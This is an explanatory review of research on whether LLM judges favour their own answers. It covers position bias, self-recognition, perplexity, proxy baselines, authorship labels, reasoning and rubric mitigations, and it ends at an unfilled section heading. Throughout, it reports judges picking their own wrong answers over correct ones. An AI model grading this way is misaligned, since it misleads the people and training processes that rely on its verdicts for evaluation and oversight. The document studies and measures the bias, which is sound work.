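# Do LLM judges prefer their own answers because those answers are better?

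## What is self-preference in an LLM judge, and why is it hard to tell from good judgement?

An LLM judge is a language model that grades text, usually written by another language model. In the most common format, pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and either picks the better answer or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also describes judges that give a single answer a mark, or that grade with the help of a reference solution. The paper found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human voters in more than 80% of cases, about as often as the humans agreed with each other, and a model's verdict costs far less than a person's.

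LLM judges are now used for much more than chatbot rankings. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists benchmarks, reward modelling (where the judge's scores steer the training of another model), self-refinement (where a model criticises and rewrites its own draft) and the oversight of AI systems. In several of these uses, the same model both writes and grades. Self-preference means that a judge chooses its own answer, whether or not that answer is better. This is not a problem when the judge's answers are better, but if the choice reflects a bias, benchmarks will overrate the judge and models that write like it, and a training loop may amplify the judge's existing habits.

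### Position bias

LLM judges also often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, which makes self-preference harder to measure. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 23.8%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of reward models, likewise describes the bias as strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

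Newer judges still show position bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, tested eight judges with each pair of answers in both orders. On average, 31.4% of verdicts changed when the order was swapped, and even the most consistent judge changed about 24% of its verdicts. The direction of the bias also varies. Claude-v1 mostly chose the first answer, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a strong bias towards the second answer in Claude-Haiku-4.5 and almost no bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

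If a judge always picks the first answer and an experimenter always puts the judge's own answer first, the judge will appear to favour itself even though authorship plays no part in its verdicts. Researchers therefore show the judge each pair in both orders and combine the results. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won both times. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues counted a win if the judge picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other, and they counted two contradictory verdicts as a tie. Others average the probabilities that the judge assigns to each answer. All of these methods cancel the position bias, but a heavily biased judge will then produce many ties, or averages close to one half, which give little information about which answer it prefers.

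### Do judges recognise their own text?

Zheng and colleagues observed that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and that Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because they had so little data, Zheng and colleagues did not conclude whether the self-preference was real.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, both of which come with human summaries, and had three models summarise them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the smallest chat version of Meta's Llama 2. Each model then saw its own summary beside one from another model or a person, without being told who wrote which.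 The researchers asked it separately which summary was better and which one it had written. The first question measures self-preference, and the second measures self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own text from the text of others. For both questions, they recorded the probability the model gave each option, averaged over the two orders in which the summaries could appear. The averaging mattered because GPT-4 reversed its choice with the order in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

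All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over human ones, but they were less consistent at recognising their own work. GPT-4 identified its summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two stronger models. When the researchers showed one summary at a time and asked whether the model had written it, only GPT-4 had any real success, but it almost never answered yes, even for summaries it had written.

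In the central experiment, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a small set of examples) to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. The effect of training on one collection of news articles carried over to the other.

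Such a line could have several causes, and the researchers tested some of them:

- Fine-tuning of any kind might have disturbed the verdicts. They trained further copies to compare length, vowel counts or readability, to answer "1" every time, or to answer at random. These copies fell on the same line.
- Fine-tuning might have improved the summaries, so that the higher marks were deserved. Judges in fact slightly preferred the originals, giving the new summaries an average score of 0.46, where 0.5 would mean indifference.
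- They also attached author labels to the summaries and then swapped them. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name. On CNN/DailyMail, and with Llama 2, the swap made no clear difference.

This is good evidence that recognition and preference are correlated, but weaker evidence that one causes the other, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. The link also appears in the copies with unrelated training, so it is not limited to models trained in recognition. But it would also appear in those copies if some third property, such as sensitivity to a certain style, drove both measures.

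Later work has not settled the question. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) split judges' own outputs by whether the judge recognised them, and found clearly more self-preference among the ones it recognised. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic cues that might reveal the author, and found that self-preference was no longer significant after accounting for quality and how harshly each judge scored. Labels alone, however, still changed the scores of identical text. A judge may well react to authorship when told who wrote a text, but have much less to go on otherwise.

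### Do judges favour text they find probable?

A rival explanation is that a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposed that judges favour familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a given model, and a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for it.

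They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, and treated the human votes as the standard. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when people preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when people preferred the other answer. They then compared the judges' verdicts with perplexity. Most of the judges they could test favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, and for four of the six the pattern looked the same whether or not the judge had written the text. But they could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, so they could not test whether perplexity explained its verdicts.

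The perplexity explanation now looks incomplete. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which had judges compare answers in different languages, found only a weak correlation between perplexity and preference (about -0.3 to -0.4). In the rubric study, some self-preference remained even among the outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. This remaining self-preference was clear on coding problems but close to zero on health questions.

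### Why a high rate of self-choice proves nothing

Both explanations presuppose a bias, but a model may also choose its own answers because they are better. Suppose a model writes the better answer in 90 of 100 comparisons with a rival. If it judges those comparisons itself and chooses its own answer 90 times, it does so the same number of times as a perfect judge would. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which a model that always beats a much weaker one can always prefer itself and be right.

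A judge can still show self-preference even if it picks its own answers the correct number of times. Suppose its answer is better in 90 of 100 comparisons, and it picks itself in 82 of those 90 and in 8 of the other 10. It picks itself 90 times in total, as it should, but it also picks its own answer four times out of five when that answer is worse. The 8 undeserved wins and 8 missed wins cancel out in the total, so finding either requires knowing which answer was better in each comparison.

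A news summary or a chat reply has no answer key to show which answer is better. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for quality, but they offer an indirect argument. When two models judge the same pairs of summaries, the rates at which they choose their own add up to more than 100%, so on some pairs each must prefer its own, and they cannot both have the better one. This shows that some self-preference goes beyond merit, but not which model chose wrongly or whether the disputed summaries differed in quality at all. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with a control for the judge's general unreliability, the excess self-preference disappeared for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

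### An outside panel as the standard of quality

There are two ways to get the missing standard. One is to use tasks whose answers can be checked against a key or by a computer, as Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues did with mathematics, factual questions and code. The other is to keep the open-ended tasks and ask other models which answer is better, as Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond the Surface*. Later papers cite both works as "Chen et al., 2025", but the two measure different things.

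Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues used three models as a panel: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They chose judges from other model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), so that no panel member would assess its own relatives. The measure of bias, which they call the DBG score, is the share of comparisons the judge awards to itself minus the share the panel awards to it. In their notation,

DBG = E[σ(δ + b)] − E[σ(δ)]

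where δ is the true gap in quality between the two answers, b is the bonus the judge gives its own text, σ is an S-shaped function that turns a gap into a probability of winning, and E is the average over all questions. With no bonus the score is zero.

Subtracting the panel's rate can change which model appears to favour its own answers. In one of their comparisons, on general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time. The panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so if anything Qwen chose its own too rarely. Llama chose its own answers exactly half the time, but the panel chose them only 45.5% of the time, which suggests that Llama favoured its own.

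The method depends on how accurate the panel is. In a check on 100 instructions, human annotators agreed with it on 74% of samples, where guessing would give about half. The panel's members agreed with one another more often, in roughly 81% to 86% of cases, so they may share tastes that people do not have. Overall win rates from the panel and from humans differed by between 1.5 and 3 points, and many of the reported scores are no larger than that. Error of that size could account for the 2.1 points reported for Qwen2.5-14B, but not the 41.7 points for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. Roytburg and colleagues warn that verdicts from outside models are no gold standard, since they can carry biases that have nothing to do with authorship. Preference for models of the same family is also still a problem in the panels that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines, even though their members never score their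 own outputs.

One problem with the formula is that the same bonus has less effect when the contest is lopsided, because σ flattens out at the ends. A bonus of 1 moves an even contest from 50% to 73%, but moves one that the judge already wins 95% of the time only to about 98%. A strong model facing a weak rival can therefore have a large bias and a small score. The panel preferred QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, in 92.4% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, and QwQ-32B preferred its own answers in 93.0%. This close to 100%, the 0.6-point gap is little guide to the size of the bonus.

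The score is also a difference between two totals, so the imaginary judge with 82 deserved and 8 undeserved choices would score zero. This probably explains part of an apparent conflict between the two Chen papers. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues report less self-preference in larger models. But Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues looked separately at the questions a judge had got wrong, and found that stronger models tended to favour themselves more on those questions.

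## When a judge picks its own wrong answer, is it favouring itself?

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues measured how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over a rival's right one, and called the result the harmful self-preference propensity (HSPP). Of the questions that the judge got wrong and the rival got right, it is the share on which the judge still picks its own answer. A high HSPP does not explain why the judge does so. Suppose a model calculates a probability as 1/4 when the correct value is 1/3, and later, acting as judge, prefers its own solution to a correct one. It may have favoured the solution because it recognised the wording as its own. The cause may instead be shared belief, meaning that the model still arrives at 1/4 when it checks the problem, so it will judge any solution ending in 1/4 correct, whoever wrote it. Or the problem may be too hard for the model to check, so that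 it guesses and picks its own solution about half the time.

An experimenter can tell these causes apart by changing which model wrote the wrong answer. A judge that is guessing will pick another model's wrong answer about as often as its own. A judge with a mistaken belief will also pick the other model's answer if it contains the same mistake, but not if it contains a different one. A judge that recognises and favours its own text will pick its own answer more often, whether or not the other model's answer contains the same mistake.

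### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

Roytburg and colleagues turned this idea into a control, the proxy baseline. They take a question that the judge J got wrong and a reference model R got right, and record the probability that J gives to its own answer when it compares the two. Then they find another model K, the proxy, that also got the question wrong, and have J compare K's answer with the same correct answer from R. The difference for question x is

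Δ(x) = p_own(x) − p_proxy(x)

where p_own is the probability that J gives to its own wrong answer and p_proxy the probability that it gives to K's, each time against R's correct answer. The researchers average each probability over both orders of presentation and, if several models failed the question, average p_proxy over those models. They then average Δ over all such questions and use a paired t-test to check whether the result is reliably above zero.

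When Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, it gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, compared with about 34.1% for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. This 20.0-point gap is statistically significant, but it comes from only 20 questions and varies a great deal with the model that wrote the correct answer. It was 38.8 points when GPT-3.5 wrote it and 4.9 points when Mistral-7B did. In the comparisons with Mistral-7B, Qwen gave its own wrong answers 99.6% and other models' wrong answers nearly 95%, so its near-certainty in the wrong verdict had little to do with authorship.

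Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 37,448 evaluation pairs from reruns of four earlier studies: Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues' checkable tasks, Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues' open-ended tasks, Panickssery and colleagues' news summaries, and the reading questions from Mahbub and Feng's *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026). Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, and about half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

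The 10.4% is a share of the whole probability that judges gave to their own inferior answers, and a judge that guessed at random would already give them 50%. Much of what the baseline removes is therefore ordinary error, which few people would have called a preference. Averages also hide large differences between judges. On MATH500, the 11 judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested gave their own wrong answers an average probability of 39%, and after the control the average gap was only 2 points. But seven of the judges had gaps below zero, which offset the gaps of the two largest Qwen models (12.4 and 20.0 points), the only significant gaps.

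The effect held up better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, where seven of the 11 judges still showed a significant gap. The gap also grew with the size of the model in both the Qwen and the Llama family:

| Judge on MMLU | Probability given to own wrong answers | Probability given to other models' wrong answers | Gap (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 | 173 |
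| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 | 145 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.8% | 39.5% | 7.3 | 109 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |

From the smallest to the last of the Llama models, the probability that the judge picks its own wrong answer rises from 19% to 65%, while the probability that it picks another model's wrong answer rises from 31% to 42%. So the larger judges are not just easier to fool in general. Factors other than size also matter, since the two 70B Llama models differ by 16 points.

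The control works only if the proxy's answer is about as bad as the judge's. In mathematics, both answers are wrong. On open-ended tasks, "inferior" means only that a panel of models preferred the rival's answer, so the judge's answer may be slightly worse than the rival's while the proxy's is much worse. Such a mismatch could explain some of Gemma-2-9B's 22.9-point gap on general instructions. Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges' win rates closely tracked those of their proxies (a correlation of 0.85), so a large systematic mismatch is unlikely, but particular answers could still be mismatched.

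Roytburg and colleagues interpret most of what the baseline removes as noise from judges that cannot assess the question. As further evidence, they compare the entropy of the verdicts, which measures how undecided a judge is and is highest when it gives each answer 50%. Judges were about as undecided over their own wrong answers as over other models' (again a correlation of 0.85). But entropy doesn't measure which answer the judge prefers. If a judge gives its own wrong answer 80% in one comparison and another model's wrong answer 20% in another, the entropy is the same in both, even though the judge strongly favours itself.

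### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng started from the hypothesis that judges favour text they recognise, so making the text harder to recognise should reduce the preference. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose one of four options and gave a short reason, and the judge saw the passage and a pair of answers. They kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The five judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.

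The stronger judges overrated themselves, while the weaker ones underrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3 beat the other models 73% of the time by its own verdicts, but 66% of the time by the answer key. It judged more accurately than Llama 4 Scout overall, but less accurately on the questions it had itself got wrong.

Mahbub and Feng asked each judge, in a separate prompt, which of the two answers it had written. On questions the judge had answered wrongly, self-recognition and self-preference correlated at 0.63. This fits the recognition hypothesis, but a judge that cannot recognise its own style might name the answer it agrees with, which would produce the same correlation.

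When another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, the judges picked their own wrong answers less often. For four additional judges, accuracy on questions where their own answer was wrong rose by 3 to 7 points. Thirty human annotators, who made 2,500 comparisons, found no difference in quality, which suggests that the edits didn't work by making the answers worse. The same edits had much less effect when a judge compared answers by two other models. This is good evidence that wording has some effect specific to the judge's own text. Over all questions with one right answer, the edits raised accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

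It is less clear that the effect depends on the judge recognising its own answers. One of the additional judges, Mistral-Small-24B, correctly identified its own answers only 8% of the time, yet it chose its own wrong answer in about 73% of the cases it decided. Mahbub and Feng also rewrote computer code in a different style without changing what it did. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own faulty code with correct code from GPT-3.5, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55% after the restyling, while its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. Wording can evidently influence a verdict even when the model cannot identify its own text. The preference for familiar text that Wataoka and colleagues proposed would fit these cases at least as well as self-recognition.

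### Evidence for shared belief

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the rival's correct answer in its own words. If judges relied only on style, self-preference should have disappeared, but the judges picked their own wrong answers more often than before any editing and became better at identifying which answer was theirs. Mahbub and Feng concluded that once style no longer separates the answers, a judge picks the one whose content it agrees with, and uses the same agreement to identify which one it wrote.

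This is plausible, but the judge had rejected the correct answer and may also have weakened the argument for it when paraphrasing. The human annotators had confirmed only that the synonym edits were harmless.

Mahbub and Feng tested whether judges follow their own style or their own belief about which option is correct. They paired the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge. A judge that followed its belief would keep its original option, while one that followed its style would switch. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option when they had written the reason for it, which Mahbub and Feng took as a sign of self-recognition. The two weaker judges became less accurate because the rival's reasoning made their own wrong option more convincing.

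A simpler explanation for both outcomes is that stronger models write better arguments and judges follow the better argument. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness. Their experiments show that both wording and content affect these verdicts, but not how much each contributes.

Roytburg and colleagues used the proxy baseline to check three of the five judges on the same questions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no self-preference: their preference for their own wrong answers was 6.5 and 7.6 percentage points lower than for other models' wrong answers. Llama 4 Scout's was 6.5 points higher. This agrees with Mahbub and Feng's finding that only the larger models have the problem, but suggests the effect is small, since Scout's total preference for its own wrong answers was 35.3%, and most of that had nothing to do with who wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues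 did not test DeepSeek-V3 on these questions, although it had shown the sharpest drop in accuracy on its own mistakes.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

A direct way to test whether authorship matters is to label answers as the judge's own or another model's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* did this with ten models from 2025 and 2026. The judges rated sets of 20 story ingredients that models had picked from a fixed list of 200, so the sets contained none of the models' own wording. Each set appeared once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

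The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and the true author made no measurable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered the scores of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the scores of sets labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of the others. The effect also appeared in ratings of research proposals, but it was smaller (0.2 points on a ten-point scale) and reversed for one criterion, feasibility.

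So information about authorship can change a verdict when everything else is equal. But stories and research proposals have no answer key, and a half-point shift in a matter of taste does not show that a label would make a judge prefer a wrong calculation to a right one.

Labelling a model's own answer does not always make the model favour it. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2026) studied models that discuss a question after seeing which earlier answer was theirs and which came from a peer. The models deferred to the peer far more often than they stuck with their own answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models ranked their own and one another's answers to doctors' questions. Without labels, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher in a list of eight than the other judges placed the same answer. Adding the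 models' names reduced this gap by about 8%. A name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" may be a weaker cue than "your own", since a model does not necessarily recognise the name its developer gave it.

Ansari and colleagues found a large preference without labels, nearly three positions for GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that the newest judges still rank their own answers unusually high. But their method compares how different judges rank the same answer, whereas the proxy baseline compares how one judge rates different answers. A judge that rates a certain treatment as best will recommend it in its own answer, and will then rank that answer higher than the other judges do, even if it can't identify the author. This consistency alone could produce the result. Physicians had not yet finished reviewing the answers, so it is also unknown whether the judge or the other models were right.

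A smaller experiment, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), tested whether models defend their own mistakes when offered a correction. Guey and Bougault had four mid-tier models write drafts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters. A program confirmed that a draft broke a rule and that the proposed edit fixed it. Models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to drafts they had just written, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same edits. The experiment found no sign of self-preference, but with 85 comparisons it could have missed an effect of up to about 13 points. The rules were also easy to check, so models had little room to persist in a mistaken belief or to guess.

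### Does the baseline subtract belief as well as noise?

The proxy baseline has a weakness if different models make the same mistakes. Suppose the judge's answer is 1/4, which is wrong, and the proxy also wrote 1/4. The judge will pick each of these answers over the correct one, so the difference will be zero. The error will then look like noise, even though the judge was not guessing.

Different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that errors in judges'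 verdicts are also correlated, with an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated observations, ten such judges provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones.

The 89.6% that the baseline removes is therefore better described as error that does not depend on who wrote the answer. Some of it is guessing and some is shared belief, in unknown proportions. The remaining 10.4% is also ambiguous. If the proxy wrote 1/5 instead of 1/4, the judge's belief in 1/4 would support only its own answer, and the resulting gap would look like self-preference even if the judge did not recognise the answer as its own.

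To address this second ambiguity, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only proxies that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that the judge's belief in that answer would support both responses equally. On average across the mathematics, coding and MMLU questions, three large judges still favoured their own version: Llama-3.3-70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight averaged zero or below. Three judges' averages changed sign from the analysis using all proxies, but all three had been within a point of zero.

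For those three large judges, agreement with the final answer does not explain the whole gap, so something in the wording or the reasoning steps must contribute. The exact sizes are less reliable, because the all-proxy averages reported with this check do not match the main results (for Gemma-2-27B, even the sign differs). The check also cannot show how much of the removed 89.6% came from guessing and how much from belief, since using a proxy with the same wrong answer subtracts both.

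How to fix the error depends on its cause. Editing the text can help if the judge is reacting to its own wording, but not if it holds a false belief. In that case, it needs a reference solution or a second judge that makes different mistakes. A judge that is guessing needs to be more capable or be allowed to declare a tie. The cause makes no difference to the result of a single comparison. Without its 20-point preference for its own text on MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B would still give the wrong answer a probability of about 34%.

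## What reduces the error, and how should models be used as evaluators?

In their main experiments, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven rival models. They allowed each judge only a single letter as its verdict, which left it no room to check either answer. They then gave five judges more room. In one condition, the same judge wrote a short chain of thought (reasoning set out before the verdict). In the other, they replaced the judge with a model of similar size distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that its developer had trained a Llama or Qwen model on long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the HSPP (how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one) of Qwen2.5-32B and its distilled counterpart:

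| Task | Verdict only | Short reasoning | R1-distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |

The other four judges followed the same pattern. In all 15 combinations of judge and task, HSPP fell with short reasoning and fell further with the distilled model. Short reasoning lowered it by about 20 points on average in mathematics and programming, but only 12 on MMLU. This makes sense, since working through a problem can expose a calculation error or a bug in a program but cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

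Only the first step is a clean comparison, because it keeps the judge and its answers the same. The distilled model writes its own answers and makes its own mistakes. Against Phi-3.5, one of the seven rivals, the 7B Qwen judge scored 9.1% with short reasoning and its distilled counterpart scored 7.1%. These figures look like one question in 11 and one in 14, so the two judges probably faced different questions, and some of the averages rest on very few cases. The drop to 5.4% in programming therefore cannot be attributed to longer reasoning alone, although the distilled model wrote about three times as much before its verdict. HSPP would also fall if reasoning merely led a judge to call more ties.

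### Does reasoning reduce self-preference or ordinary error?

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the short-reasoning test with the same five judges and subtracted their proxy baseline, the preference a judge also shows for other models' wrong answers. They concluded that the benefit was inconsistent. On MATH500, the remaining gap rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B, but fell from 12.4 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-32B.

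They also describe a rise on MMLU. The raw preference for wrong answers did rise for four of the five judges, but the gap over the baseline fell for all five, most clearly for Qwen2.5-7B (from 10.3 to −4.8 points). Across all three tasks, the gap fell in 11 of 15 judge-task combinations, which is more favourable to reasoning than their summary suggests. However, the runs with and without reasoning differ greatly in size (765 cases against 66 for Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU), so differences between the questions may explain part of the change.

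The two studies differ most in their results for judges that don't use reasoning. In programming, both measured Qwen2.5-32B's preference for its own wrong answers at 30.1% with reasoning. Without it, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues report 50.2%, while Roytburg and colleagues report only 15.3%. Adding reasoning therefore appears to reduce the preference substantially in Chen's study but roughly double it in Roytburg's. One possible reason is that Chen's study counted verdicts, while Roytburg's averaged the probabilities behind them.

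There is little evidence that reasoning removes self-preference in newer judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on IFEval, a test of whether models follow explicit instructions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that reasoning before the verdict sometimes increased it slightly. Both papers measured how much more a judge favours its own text than other text, whereas HSPP also includes ordinary mistakes. Reasoning probably helps mainly by making the judge more accurate, which is a good enough reason to use it on problems that can be worked through.

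### Are stronger judges safer?

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues also recommend using more capable judges. The overall harm depends on two quantities:

harmful verdicts = e × h

where e is the share of all questions on which the judge's answer is wrong and the rival's is right, and h is HSPP. A stronger judge has a lower e but often a higher h, while reasoning lowers h.

Suppose a weaker judge has an e of 30% and an h of 40%. It wrongly favours its own answer on 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of questions. A stronger judge with an e of 10% and an h of 80% does so on 8%, even though it is twice as likely to favour its own answer when that answer is wrong. If reasoning lowers the stronger judge's h to 50%, the figure drops to 5%. But with an e of 20% and an h of 80%, the stronger judge would wrongly favour its own answer on 16% of questions and be the worse choice.

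Whether a judge is right to prefer its own answer depends on the rival too, since a strong rival is more often right when the judge is wrong. On MMLU questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 92.7% of the cases where it preferred its own answer to that of the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, but in only 45.0% of the cases where it preferred its own answer to GPT-4o's. A judge that looks reliable when compared with weak models may therefore judge its own answers poorly against those of a strong one.

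They also recommend checking how well a model answers questions in a field before using it as a judge there. Across their 11 judges, the correlation between answering and judging accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.90, so this is a reasonable way to shortlist judges, but testing the judging itself is safer. Yang and colleagues gave each of 20 models 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, according to two other models. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, both large reasoning models, picked the better answer only 55% and 51% of the time, little better than guessing. The prompt required a one-letter reply, which may have hurt their performance, but an evaluator who chose them for their ability to answer questions would have missed the problem.

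Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues also suggest sending each question to the model that performs best in its field, though they did not test such a system. That model is often one of those being evaluated, so it would be grading its own answers. It would be better to have it judge only other models' answers. Even then, it may prefer a wrong answer that matches the one it would have given.

### Do rubrics or separate criteria help?

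With a rubric, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet instead of choosing between two answers. The rubric study tested 12 judges on criteria that a program could check. For each judge, the study divided the rate at which the judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judges had to predict whether code would pass particular tests. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its few mistakes fell disproportionately on its own code.

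A strong model's failures may be harder to spot. When the researchers compared only outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, while GPT-5's was still about 14. Difficulty may explain much of GPT-oss-120B's ratio, but not GPT-5's. On IFEval the ratios were much smaller, between about 1.0 and 1.5, and few were statistically significant. Rubrics produced less self-preference than pairwise comparisons, but were not clearly better than asking for one overall score.

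The study also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. The reference was a majority vote of five models, so the results show disagreement with other judges rather than proven error. After correcting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points more out of 100 than the reference did, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more. But both Llama judges were less likely to overrate their own answers than those of unrelated models. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that deduct points, so the wording of a rubric can affect how much a judge favors itself.

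In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, the judges had five broad scoring criteria. When the researchers removed the criteria on a smaller sample, the judges' preference for their own answers hardly changed (1.26 places in the ranking without the criteria, 1.22 with them). Criteria this broad evidently still let a judge favour the kind of answer it would give itself.

Yang and colleagues tried to break the comparison into smaller decisions. They first had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers to 100 everyday requests, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They then measured how often a judge picked its own answer whichever order the two appeared in, and subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer when two other models had written the pair. The result ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model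 from the Chinese company Meituan, to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models clearly favoured themselves and nine favoured others, so the direction of the bias varies even among recent models.

For four models with a strong self-preference, the researchers replaced the single verdict with separate verdicts on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. This reduced the measured bias by 31.5% on average, without noticeably weakening the judges' ability to recognise clearly better answers. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three was below 20%.

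The method is easy to try because it changes only the prompt. It may well help when an attractive style influences the whole verdict. But a judge that mistakes a wrong calculation for a correct one will probably rate it as both more accurate and more logical, and the experiment did not test questions of that kind. The measure also cannot fully separate self-preference from a general preference for certain kinds of answers. A judge that favours short answers and writes short answers will pick its own more often than average, even if authorship has no effect on its choice.

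### When does a judge from another family help?

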